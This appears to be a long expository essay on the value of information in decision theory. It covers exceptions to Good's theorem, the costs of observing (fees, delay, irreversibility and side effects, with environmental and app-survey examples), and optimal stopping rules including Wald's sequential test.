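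Schwarz concludes that even in causal decision theory, a sound proof that free information is always worth having needs extra conditions, which are hard to state simply. Few ordinary decisions involve a reliable predictor of whether the agent will look, but the cases that do show that Good's formula for the value of looking is a shortcut. Before using it, an agent should check that the act of looking gives it no information beyond the result.

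### Trusting one's later belief

Good's agent knows that it will handle the information properly. Skyrms imagines two agents who can't count on this and so have no reason to gather information before acting. One is a prisoner about to receive a mindworm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who forms the right belief and then picks the worst act.

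The drilling example illustrates how much error an agent can tolerate. If the prospector did the reverse of what the survey supported, he would drill only after negative results, for an expected payoff of −16.4, which is 18.4 worse than having no survey. If he has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the survey is still worth 12.9, and it becomes harmful only when the chance exceeds 47%. But a survey that was barely worth having would become harmful at a much lower chance of error.

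The agent doesn't have to use Bayes' rule, however. Someone who glimpses a cloth in poor light may become 70% confident that it is green without learning any particular fact for certain. Paul Graves showed that the theorem covers this kind of learning, and Skyrms reduced what it needs to a single condition:

P(q | my later probability of q is x) = x

In other words, the agent now trusts its future belief. Its expected posterior therefore equals its prior, just as the prospector's 0.63 and 0.10 average to 0.3. The best expected payoff is a convex function of belief, so its average over the later beliefs is at least its value at the present one. This proves the theorem without assuming anything about what causes the belief to change.

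Ulysses did not meet the condition. He expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but he thought they would be just as dangerous if it did. So it was reasonable for him to avoid hearing the song, and to make sure he couldn't steer the ship if he heard it.

The theorem also assumes that an agent who looks first will then act. Skyrms describes someone who can always get more free information and can put off the decision for any finite time. Each look seems worth taking, but a person who takes them all never acts. An agent therefore has to judge a whole policy of looking, including the chance that it never leads to a decision.

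### A clock without numbers

Suppose a clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and no marks on its face. We number the directions from 0 to 59. Someone who glances at the clock can tell where the hand is to within one position. If it points to 53, he learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Ahmed and Salow offer him two bets before he looks, each costing 60 cents. ODD pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it is at an even number. If he doesn't look, he gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so he buys neither and loses nothing. If he glances when the hand is at 53, he can narrow its position to 52, 53 or 54. He therefore gives EVEN a two-in-three chance, buys it and loses. He would lose in the same way at every position, because the neighbours of an odd number are even and vice versa. He knows this in advance, so he should pay not to look.

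The theorem fails because the things he might learn overlap. "52, 53 or 54" and "51, 52 or 53" are both true when the hand is at 52 or 53, so they don't form a partition. He also can't tell exactly what evidence he has. If he knew his evidence was "52, 53 or 54", he could work out that the hand was at 53, because only that position produces it.

One of the three objections Ahmed and Salow consider comes from some philosophers who hold that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the description of the glance must be wrong. They don't claim to settle that dispute, but they say "look before you leap" can hardly be a truism if it depends on a contested account of perception.

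Another objection is that people can't act on evidence unless they know they have it. Ahmed and Salow answer with an old story about a hunting dog that comes to three paths, smells no quarry on two of them, and takes the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without knowing anything about its beliefs.

The last objection is that a real glance would leave the person most confident of the true position. If he gave it a probability of 0.8, and each neighbouring position 0.1, he would buy the winning bet. This objection holds for many glances, but not all. With 0.4 on the true position and 0.3 on each neighbour, he would still give the losing bet a 0.6 chance, and would buy it at 55 cents. This problem can arise whenever each neighbour gets more than 0.25. Most instruments avoid it by displaying a definite reading. A prospector can tell that a survey report reads "positive", even if the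 report is wrong about the oil.

Schwarz uses the crime novel to argue that the problem is more widespread. The reader's enjoyment depends on his not knowing who the villain is, not on which character it is. If we describe what he learns as "the butler did it", the theorem wrongly implies that the novel is as enjoyable as before. A correct description is "the butler did it, and I know it". But then every possible discovery includes his knowing the ending, so the discoveries omit the case in which he doesn't and no longer form a partition. In most decisions this makes no practical difference, because nothing of value depends on the agent's ignorance.

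### Several probabilities at once

The prospector might have no single figure for the chance of oil. If one geologist says 0.2 and another says 0.4, he may have no good reason to choose between them. Some theorists represent such a belief by a set of probabilities, and Good's theorem can fail for an agent with beliefs of this kind.

Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. There are ten black and ten white marbles in all, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The chance of black is exactly 0.5, however the marbles are divided. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white therefore has an expected payoff of 1.

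Now suppose that the agent can learn for free which urn the coin selected. That urn may hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so learning which one it is widens his probability for black from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0 to 1, an effect statisticians call dilation. The expected payoff of the bet then ranges from −1 to 3.

Under one decision rule, gamma-maximin, he chooses the act with the highest minimum expected payoff. Once he learns which urn it is, he refuses the bet, because its minimum expected payoff is −1 and refusing pays 0. He can foresee that he will refuse whichever urn the coin selects. If he stays ignorant, he takes the bet, which has an expected payoff of 1, so he would pay anything up to 1 not to find out. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed similar cases in 2008, and *When Ignorance is Bliss* also concludes that an agent with a set of probabilities is occasionally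 better off ignoring information.

Bradley and Steele set out three claims that can't all be true: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence; it is not irrational to have a set of probabilities; and every plausible rule for acting on such a set endorses paying to avoid evidence in some cases. In response, they distinguish rules that require the payment from rules that only permit it. The rule they favour excludes an act only if some other act has a higher expected payoff on every probability in the set. In the urn case, it lets the agent either take or refuse the bet once he knows the urn. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, and add that, given earlier results, no other rule can do better. Someone who thinks such payments are always irrational may still object to a rule that permits them.

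Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, shows that whether free information can do harm depends on when the agent chooses. Suppose the agent uses gamma-maximin to choose a complete plan before looking, with an act for each possible signal. If the available plans include those that ignore the signal, the value of information is never negative, because anything the agent could have done without the signal is still an option, with the same minimum expected payoff. In the urn case, the plan "bet whichever urn it is" has an expected payoff of 1 on every probability in the set, so learning the urn does no harm.

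Free information can have negative value if the agent has to respond to it. Suppose there are two coins, one visible and one hidden, that either always match or always differ, and the agent has no idea which. A bet wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they differ, and the agent can refuse the bet and get 0. If it must bet after one face of the visible coin and refuse after the other, it bets half the time, and its minimum expected payoff is −0.5, which is 0.5 less than if it always refused. Iskandar observes that people who commission research can normally ignore inconclusive findings, so this seldom arises in practice.

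Using a set of probabilities also makes it harder to say what information is worth. In Iskandar's model of a treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy, perfect information about the model's inputs is worth about £329 per patient under the reference probabilities. Other probabilities that fit the evidence give values from about £84 to £514, and some of them favour a different treatment. For someone who uses gamma-maximin, the information is worth about £189.

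The gamma-maximin figure can also lie outside the range. For example, suppose one act pays 1 in the first of two states and −1 in the second, and another act pays the reverse. Perfect information is worth at most 1 to anyone with a single probability for each state. An agent who has no idea of the probabilities can be sure only of −1 without the information and of 1 with it, so the information is worth 2. If the agent could choose between the acts by tossing a coin, the minimum expected payoff without information would rise to 0, and the value of the information would fall to 1.

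### Caring about the spread of payoffs

The wildcatter who paid extra for insurance was averse to risk, but his preferences still fitted expected utility, since each further dollar was simply worth less to him. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows a different kind of caution. An agent starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well:

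REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the lowest payoff, u₂ the next lowest, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a one-in-two chance of an improvement gets a weight of only one quarter.

Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, works through a case with r(p) = p² in which the agent should refuse free evidence. He must choose one of two lotteries:

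| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

If he chooses now, he prefers A:

REU(A) = 0 + (1/2)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 1 ≈ 0.278

REU(B) = −1 + (5/6)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 4 ≈ 0.139

A free experiment would tell him whether state 3 is the true one. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If it isn't, state 1 has a chance of 1/3 and state 2 a chance of 2/3, and he then prefers B:

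REU(A) = 1 + (1/3)² × 1 ≈ 1.11

REU(B) = −1 + (2/3)² × 5 ≈ 1.22

So if he runs the experiment, he will get B's payoffs in every state. He now values those at 0.139, against 0.278 for A, so he prefers not to run it. An expected-utility maximiser would choose B from the start, with an expected payoff of 1.17 against 0.67 for A, and would be indifferent to the experiment.

The two lotteries pay the same in state 3, so under the Independence condition, ruling that state out could not reverse his preference. Here it does, because the chance of getting 0 anyway affects how much B's extra risk matters to him. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that this pattern is general. An agent will refuse to find out whether an event occurred if the agent strictly prefers one act to another, would strictly prefer the other after learning that the event had occurred, and would get the same payoff from both if it had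 not.

Ahmed and Salow's tax example shows why such preferences need not be foolish. Suppose the government cares about equality across the country as well as total income. Choosing the best tax system for each region separately may produce a worse result for the whole country, because it ignores differences between regions. A risk-averse agent who chooses separately after each signal likewise ignores how his payoffs vary from one signal to another.

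The usual argument against him is that he can be exploited. A bookmaker who knew his preferences could charge him a dollar to withhold the information, and he would then be paying for a lottery he could have had for free. Ahmed and Salow list several replies. Such bookmakers hardly exist, and people could avoid them. The free lottery also wasn't really available to him if he knew he would choose differently once he had the information. Some philosophers go further and say that a person must be rational at each moment but not over time. Two prisoners who each act rationally may still do worse than if they had cooperated, and one person who acts rationally on both Monday and Tuesday may likewise do worse than if he had coordinated his choices across the two days.

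Expected utility also has awkward consequences. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if someone's utility for money has diminishing returns, and he always declines an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, then he must also decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Ahmed and Salow conclude that Independence is too controversial for a supposed truism to depend on, but not that it is false.

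### Keeping to the plan that looked best

Ye describes two responses to these failures. Some writers, including Wakker and Rachael Briggs, count it heavily against a decision theory if it leads people to avoid free evidence. Others accept such theories and give up the idea that free evidence is always worth having.

The first reading has little force in the cases of the novel, the match and the mindworm, where any sensible theory would advise against looking. It has more force against gamma-maximin and risk-weighted utility. Under both, the agent refuses the evidence because he expects it to lead him to a choice he now thinks worse. His refusal is then as reasonable as Ulysses's precautions. But the rule itself needs defending, because it makes him expect to disagree with himself even when he has not misread anything or lost his judgment.

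Defenders of risk-weighted utility can answer that, as Ahmed and Salow point out, evidence that doesn't settle a question can move a belief away from the truth as well as towards it. Expected-utility theory implies that the likely gains always outweigh this danger. Someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may disagree, and it would be circular to prove him wrong by assuming that free evidence is always worth having. So the refusals are a drawback of these theories, but they don't refute them.

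Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's principle with one that both sides can accept. Under their principle, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, a gambler could program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another, without ever finding out which. Having this option can't hurt him, because he could also program the same bet for both metals. In the clock case, a device that bought ODD when the hand was at an odd number and EVEN otherwise would win 40 cents every time, which a glance at the clock does not achieve.

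Ye thinks this principle is on the right track but too weak. An agent that acts at once already makes its act depend on the answer to a trivial question, such as whether a two-headed coin will land heads, so the principle never requires the agent to look for anything more informative. It also covers only evidence that forms a partition.

Ye's own principle concerns an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before the experiment. If two experiments are free, such an agent should always prefer the one that is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because it allows every plan that the other does.

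In a simplified example with a four-position clock, following the principle makes a harmful glance useful. Ye supposes that the person interprets his evidence correctly 80% of the time and otherwise makes one of two equally likely mistakes. He can expect to lose 40 cents if he updates in the usual way and buys the bet that then looks better, but to gain 20 cents if he decides beforehand to buy the opposite bet each time.

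Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should stick to a plan in this way. Supporters of "resolute" choice say it is inconsistent to judge a plan best, see the event it provided for, and then do something else. Supporters of "sophisticated" choice reply that people should act on what they prefer at the time, and predict their later choices instead of pretending to control them. Ye takes no side, and the new principle applies only to people who are certain they will keep to the plan.

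An agent who doubts this may be able to commit to a plan in advance. In the two-lottery example, he could commit to A before running the experiment. The experiment would then do him no harm, but it wouldn't help him either, because A is already the best plan by his present standards.

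## What looking costs: resources, time and side effects

Good's theorem covers free observations, but most observations take money or time, or harm the thing examined. The prospector subtracts the survey's price from his total, multiplies later payoffs by a number below 1 to account for delay, and lowers the payoffs to account for damage. Estimating the losses an opponent inflicts after noticing the survey also requires game theory.

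### Fee, delay and damage in the drilling example

The survey raises the prospector's expected payoff from 2 to 18.4, so he is still 11.4 better off after paying the fee of 5. If the survey takes time, economists multiply the later payoff by a discount factor d, which is what one unit of money at the end of the delay is worth today. The prospector pays the fee at once but collects from the well later, so surveying is worth 18.4d − 5. This is more than the 2 he expects without the survey if d is above 7/18.4, or about 0.38. At an interest rate of 10% a year, d stays above that level for delays of up to about ten years.

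He can wait so long because drilling now is worth almost nothing to him. Someone who put the chance of oil at 0.5 would expect 30 from drilling now and 36 from surveying first, before the fee. For her, d would have to be above 0.97, so she would need the result within about three and a half months. The discount applies to everything she expects to earn from the well, not only to the 6 that the survey adds.

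Other delays cost the same amount per month however large the prize is. If the prospector paid rent of 1 a month on the site, he could wait up to 11.4 months for the survey. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) uses this kind of fixed penalty for time. Its agent chooses between a known reward and an uncertain one, gets noisy readings of the uncertain one at regular intervals, and has to move to a reward to collect it. In the paper's numerical experiments, holding off was often best when the rewards were hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting was small.

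They also prove a limit on how many readings can be worth waiting for. After j readings, one more can raise the expected reward by at most σ/√(2πj(j+1)), where σ is the standard deviation of a reading's error. If σ is 10, this maximum gain is 2.8 after the first reading and 0.9 after the fourth. If waiting for each reading costs 1 and collecting the reward costs nothing, no reading after the fourth can be worth the wait.

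A survey can also reduce the payoff it is meant to help secure. Suppose the survey crew's explosives crack the rock and lower the payoff of a successful well by x. If the prospector surveys first, he gets a successful well only if there is oil and the survey detects it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The damage therefore costs him 0.24x on average, and he should order the survey if this is less than 11.4, which means x must be below 47.5. He can accept a survey that would destroy almost half the profit from a good well because he usually won't have a good well to damage. If the crew instead ruined a farmer's field and the prospector had to pay for it whatever they found, the limit would be 11.4.

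Delay can also do harm. Finkel (2012), in a commentary on *Understanding the Value of Business Information*, counts harm that builds up during an investigation as part of the information's cost. In his example, a pollutant kills an uncertain number of people each year, 29.6 on average, and the regulator values a life at $1 million. The regulator can do nothing, or make polluters spend either $10 million a year to prevent 80% of the deaths or $20 million to prevent 96%. Given what the regulator knows now, the $10 million controls are the best choice, with an expected total cost of $15.9 million a year including the remaining deaths. Learning the exact death toll would save about $8 million a year, mostly because the pollutant may turn out to be nearly harmless.

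If the regulator did nothing during a one-year study, that year would cost an expected $29.6 million in deaths, $13.7 million more than with the $10 million controls. Even if the study gave a perfect answer, it would take about 20 months to make up the difference. An agent that can reverse its action can often act and learn at the same time. The regulator could impose the $10 million controls at once, then drop or tighten them when the results arrived.

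### Waiting before an irreversible act

Drilling is irreversible because the prospector can't recover the 40 he loses on a dry well. Suppose he will learn next year, for free, from work already under way next door whether there is oil. He would then drill only if there was, so waiting is worth 30 discounted by one year, or 27.3 at 10% interest. That is more than the 2 he expects from drilling now or the 13.4 from an immediate survey, after its fee.

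If he waited a year and learned nothing, he could expect 2d. Learning the truth therefore adds 28d, the value of perfect information discounted by a year. But waiting loses him 2 − 2d, because a project worth 2 now is worth only 2d if he postpones it for a year.

This result depends on how much of the loss is permanent. If he could recover the full 40 as soon as a well proved dry, drilling now would be worth 30, and waiting would only postpone the profit. If he could recover a fraction φ of it, drilling now would be worth 2 + 28φ, and he should wait the year unless φ was above about 0.9.

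Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, brought this reasoning into environmental economics. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model. A society can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the society learns the later benefits of each use just before the second period. A planner who overlooks this learning compares the two uses by their expected benefits. One who allows for it knows that she will be able to choose the better use once the benefits are known. If the land is still undeveloped, this raises its expected value by

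E[max(benefit of preserving, benefit of developing)] − max(E[benefit of preserving], E[benefit of developing])

where E stands for the expected value. Economists call this quasi-option value. Like the value of any information, it is an expected maximum minus a maximum expectation, but the planner gets it only if she hasn't developed the land already. Fisher shows that it is equivalent to the option to postpone an investment, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. It doesn't depend on risk aversion.

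The OECD's *Quasi-option value* applies the idea to a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest for good yields 320 if it turns out to contain very valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it yields 140. If the two cases are equally likely, committing now to keep the forest for good is worth 190 on average, while keeping it for now and deciding later is worth 230. Clearing the forest at once is therefore justified only if it is worth more than 230, but a conventional cost-benefit analysis would set the threshold at 190.

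There are few estimates of how much the chance to learn before committing matters in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation, but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It mattered far more in a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, where the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and the question was hypothetical.

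The argument for waiting also depends on the information arriving by itself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed their society learns as time passes, whether or not it develops the land. If the prospector could find out about the oil only by drilling, waiting a year would be worth 2d, which is less than 2. The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When an agent can choose how much to develop, and benefits are not proportional to the amount, uncertainty doesn't always favour holding back.

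### When delay does the lasting harm

Waiting can also be irreversible. A prospector who thinks there is a 0.8 chance of oil expects 72 from drilling now and 80 if he first learns whether the oil is there. If he can find out for free in a year, waiting is worth 72.7 today at 10% interest, slightly more than drilling now. But if there is more than about a 1% chance that the oil will drain away before then, he should drill now.

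Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, studies a policy that involves both kinds of irreversibility. Society can't recover what it spends on ending emissions, and it can't quickly remove a pollutant once it is in the environment. In his example, ending the emissions costs $2 billion, and each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the annual damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Acting now has an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion, so a conventional analysis would recommend it. Waiting ten years, and then acting only if the damage rises to $30, increases the expected net benefit by $87 million.

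That calculation assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million, because emissions during the ten years do damage for longer.

Greater uncertainty about the damage favours waiting, as long as the average expected damage stays the same. If the two possible figures are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, and the pollutant disappears at 2% a year, the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. By waiting, society can avoid spending $2 billion on a pollutant that turns out to do little harm, and the less harm it does, the greater this benefit. If the damage turns out to be high, society ends the emissions whether or not it has waited. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

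When a species is in decline, conservationists have to choose between studying and acting. Martin, Nally and colleagues, in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, attribute the loss of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, to a failure to act quickly on evidence that its numbers were falling fast. Its loss was Australia's first mammal extinction in 50 years.

Acting early isn't always better, though. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* considers when to take a species' entire remaining population into captivity. Delay risks further decline, but captive breeding may also fail. Waiting gives protection in the wild another chance to work and gives managers time to learn how fast the population is shrinking.

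Research can also take money away from action. *Half of resources in threatened species conservation plans are allocated to research* (Buxton, Avery-Gomm and colleagues, 2020) examined plans for 2,328 threatened species in the United States, New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales. On average, the plans assigned half of their budgets to research and monitoring, and species whose plans assigned a larger share tended to fare worse. Among American species that had declined in at least nine of eleven status reports, the median share was 70%.

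These figures don't show that the research caused the declines. Buxton and colleagues note that managers may know less about the most threatened species, or may be afraid to intervene when failure could mean extinction. They cite more direct evidence from a value-of-information study of koalas, which found that research should take no more than 1.7% of the recovery budget. Research can also make action possible. The 1990 plan for the Florida scrub jay consisted entirely of research and monitoring. Geneticists later found that the birds can rarely cross gaps between patches of habitat, and a new draft plan allocates less than 1% of spending to research and most of the rest to protecting and buying unbroken habitat.

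### The lit match

In the film scene that Skyrms recalls, Costello lights a match to make sure that it is dry. The test is free, immediate and always right, but the information has no value because he needs a match that will light later and can no longer use this one.

The test would make sense if he had a box of matches that had either all stayed dry or all got wet. By striking one, he would learn whether the rest were dry, and he could weigh the loss of one match against the value of knowing.

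Most side effects are milder than this and leave the thing examined usable but somewhat worse. Each may be too small to matter on its own, but an agent that measures every day also has to consider their combined effect.

### Surveys that tire people out

The depression app that Gao and colleagues describe, whose questionnaires can wear out its users, is an example of what they call an Actively Observable Markov Decision Process. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated action in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's choices. In this version part of the state is hidden, so it is a kind of POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process). Each day has four steps:

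1. The agent sees part of the state, and may also get a rough signal about the hidden part.
2. It decides whether to measure. If it does, it learns the hidden part exactly.
3. It chooses a control action, such as sending a message.
4. The next state follows, with probabilities that depend on the present state, the control action and whether the agent measured. The day's payoff depends on this next state.

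Measuring has no immediate price. Its only cost is that it can make later states worse.

To find the best policy, Gao and colleagues use Bellman equations, which define the value of a choice in terms of the best choice at the next step. They need two equations because the agent makes two choices a day, first whether to measure and then which control action to take. In the first equation, the value of measuring, or of not measuring, is the expected value of the best control action that can follow, with a small discount for time. An agent that measures can pick the best action for each possible hidden state instead of one action for all of them. In the second equation, the value of a control action is the day's expected payoff plus the discounted expected value of the better choice, to measure or not, on the next day. The second equation includes the side effects of measuring because measuring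 today changes the probabilities of tomorrow's states.

The advantage of measuring over not measuring is the sum of an immediate effect and a delayed effect. The immediate effect is the gain from choosing today's control action with full knowledge of the state and, as in Good's theorem, is never negative. The delayed effect is how much measuring changes the value of the future, and it can be negative. If the drilling survey damages the well, its immediate effect is 16.4 and its delayed effect is −0.24x.

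Measuring also helps an agent that doesn't yet know how its environment works. In an ordinary POMDP, the number of trials it needs to find a nearly optimal policy may grow exponentially with the length of the task. Gao and colleagues prove that when the agent can measure, the number grows only polynomially with the task's length and the numbers of states and actions. Measuring identifies the hidden state, so the agent can distinguish states that would otherwise look the same. The proof covers tasks with a fixed length, finitely many states, and payoffs that depend only on the visible part of the state. An agent that has learned how the environment works may still have to measure, because the hidden state keeps changing at random.

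The approach was tested in a simulation of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk more. Each day, the agent can send a survey about how committed the user is to being active, and it can then send a suggestion to go for a walk. The user's commitment is both the hidden state and the reward. Surveys and suggestions both reduce the user's engagement with the app, which makes the suggestions less effective. The agent also gets a rough signal of commitment without a survey, from how often the user is active unprompted.

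The researchers built 42 simulated users from the data of 42 real participants, and ran each method 50 times in each scenario. They varied how much harm a survey does and how strongly a user's commitment alters the effect of a suggestion, which determines how useful a survey is. The table gives both as average effect sizes, in standard deviations of the random variation in commitment. The new method, "Active", learns when to measure. Of the other two, one measures every day and one never measures. Each cell shows the method that gained the most.

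| Usefulness of knowing commitment | No harm from surveys | Harm of 0.010 | Harm of 0.039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Always | Never | Never |
| 0.119 | Always | Active | Never |
| 0.191 | Always | Active | Never |

The active method did best when surveys were useful and only slightly harmful. When surveys were harmless, it did almost as well as measuring every day. At the highest level of harm, it fell behind at first because it had to send surveys to discover that they were harmful, but its total later grew faster than that of the method that never measured. It also estimated what influences commitment almost as accurately as the method that measured every day, so a small number of surveys was enough to learn those influences. Without the free signal, the method that never measured did much worse.

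The simulation shows that the method can find a sensible balance, but it doesn't show how often a real app should survey people. The original data contained no surveys of this kind, so the researchers set the amount of harm by hand. The learning guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the payoff is hidden and the variables are continuous.

### Why a fixed fee is not enough

Charging the agent a fixed fee for each measurement, as Krale and colleagues do, is simpler and works well for a laboratory test with a set price. But the fee is the same in every state and doesn't change the state, so it misrepresents side effects that vary or accumulate.

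Suppose a walking suggestion gives a user 1 unit of benefit a day, and each survey permanently lowers that daily benefit by 0.02 units. A survey then reduces the total benefit by 2 units if the programme has 100 days left, and by 0.2 units if it has 10. An agent that assumed a fixed loss of 1 unit per survey would send too many surveys at the start and too few at the end.

An agent that recorded the harm as fees would also send suggestions that weren't worth sending. Suppose each suggestion annoys the user by 0.5. After 25 surveys, a suggestion does only 0.5 of good, which just offsets the annoyance, so any further survey makes suggestions not worth sending. The agent would have recorded 25 fees but would still count each suggestion as worth 1, so it would keep sending them.

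The drilling example shows the same two errors. If the survey lowers a good well's payoff by 20, the expected loss is 4.8 for a prospector who puts the chance of oil at 0.3 and 8 for one who puts it at 0.5, so no single fee is right for both. The damage also raises the chance of oil at which drilling breaks even from 0.29 to 0.33. A prospector who treated the damage as a fee would still use 0.29, and would drill when he should leave if his estimate after the survey fell between the two.

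In the HeartSteps simulation, Gao and colleagues also tried Dyna-ATMQ, Krale and colleagues' fixed-fee method. Even with the best of the four fees they tried, it generally earned less than the other methods. It also had to sort the continuous variables into 64 states, which made small changes in commitment hard to detect, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the fixed fee.

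## When to stop looking

So far the prospector has ordered one survey, or several in a batch. If he orders them one at a time, he can read each result before deciding whether to pay for another. He then needs a stopping rule, which specifies, for each belief he might hold, whether to keep observing or act. We assume that the oil stays where it is in the meantime and that no rival can drill first.

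### Acting now or looking once more

Suppose each survey costs 2.5, is 80% accurate and errs independently of the others. If the prospector's belief in oil is p, he can leave for 0, drill for an expected payoff of 140p − 40, or order another survey. Let V(p) be his expected payoff if he makes the best choice now and at every later step. Then

V(p) = max{0, 140p − 40, −2.5 + expected V(p′)}

where p′ is his belief after the next result. This is a Bellman equation, like those for the depression app. The third term covers everything he might do after the next survey, including ordering more. Past fees don't appear, because he can't get that money back whatever he does.

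V is on both sides of the equation, so we can't simply read off the answer. The usual method is to limit the number of surveys and work backwards. Yu (2026), in *CC-AOS*, sets out the recursion before training a neural network to solve many such problems at once. With no surveys left, the prospector must act, so V(p) is the larger of 0 and 140p − 40. With one left, he compares that figure with the average of what he could get after each result, minus the fee. Those values feed into the calculation for two surveys, and so on. Starting from his prior of 0.3, this gives:

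| Most surveys he may order | Expected payoff after fees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 18.9 |
| No limit | 19.2 |

With no limit on surveys, he should continue until the numbers of positive and negative results differ by two. This takes 2.9 surveys on average, and he makes the wrong choice 5.9% of the time. If he orders all the surveys together, the best number is three. That costs about the same, but he makes the wrong choice 10.4% of the time and the expected payoff is only 16.5.

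The right choice at a given belief can depend on how many surveys are left. After one positive result, the prospector's belief is 0.63. If he can order only one more survey, he should drill at once, because he would drill whatever it showed. If he can order two more, he should order the next one, because two negative results would make him leave.

### The band of beliefs in which to go on

A complete plan, such as "survey until one side leads by two", has one expected payoff if there is oil and another if the ground is dry. Weighting these payoffs by the belief p gives a straight line in p. V is the highest of these lines at each belief, so its graph is convex, meaning it never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points.

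V is never below the line for drilling now, and it meets that line at p = 1, where another survey would only waste money. If V also meets the line at some lower belief, it must follow the line between the two points. He should therefore drill at every belief from some threshold up to certainty of oil. By the same argument, he should leave at every belief from certainty of dry ground up to some lower threshold. He should keep looking between the two thresholds, unless surveys cost so much that the thresholds meet.

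| Fee per survey | Leave below | Drill above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The band disappears when the fee is above about 17.1, and the prospector then acts at once, according to which side of the break-even point his belief is on. At the original fee of 5, one survey takes his belief to 0.63 or 0.10, both just outside the band, so he stops after one and the net value of 11.4 calculated earlier is still right. If the fee is below about 4.86, he should order a second survey after a positive result.

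A higher fee narrows the band in general, as *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2026) proves for observations that arrive continuously. The observer watches a noisy, drifting quantity, pays for each unit of time, and must decide which of two patterns of drift is producing it. If the fee rises, the new band lies inside the old one, and the decision comes no later on any possible path of the data. This is because a higher fee makes every plan that involves watching worse but leaves the payoff of stopping unchanged, so the observer should still stop wherever that was already best. The proof also covers cases where the strength of the signal depends on the current reading. The best choice then depends on both the observer's belief and the reading, so the edges of the band vary with the reading.

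### Wald's test

The theory of stopping rules grew out of a wartime problem that Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* relates in Friedman's words. The US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. Statisticians would normally have specified a number of paired firings, say 1,000, and declared a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. A Navy captain objected that this could be wasteful, because an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was better. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis couldn't solve the problem, so they took it to Abraham Wald, who published his solution as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

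Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses. After each observation, the observer divides the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. The observer continues while this ratio lies between two fixed limits, and accepts the favoured hypothesis once it reaches either one. The test needs no prior, but an observer who has one can multiply the ratio by the prior odds to get the posterior odds. The two limits then correspond to two posterior probabilities, and the observer continues while their belief lies between them.

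Suppose someone starts with even odds that there is oil and uses tests that are 80% accurate. Each positive result multiplies the odds of oil by 4 and each negative result divides them by 4, so only the difference between the number of positive and negative results matters. If she stops when one kind of result outnumbers the other by three, the odds that the majority is right are 4³ = 64 to 1, and her chance of error is 1/65, or about 1.5%.

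Each test moves the lead towards the truth by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. She stops when the lead reaches 3, which is in the right direction with probability 64/65 and the wrong direction with probability 1/65, an average of 2.91 towards the truth. She therefore needs 2.91/0.6, or about 4.8, tests on average. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives the general formula.

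If she fixed the number of tests in advance and went with the majority, nine tests would err 2.0% of the time and eleven would err 1.2%, so she would need eleven to do as well. The sequential test usually needs fewer because the first three results agree 52% of the time, and she can then stop. But about one case in 40 takes more than eleven tests, which could be a problem for someone with a strict limit on time or money.

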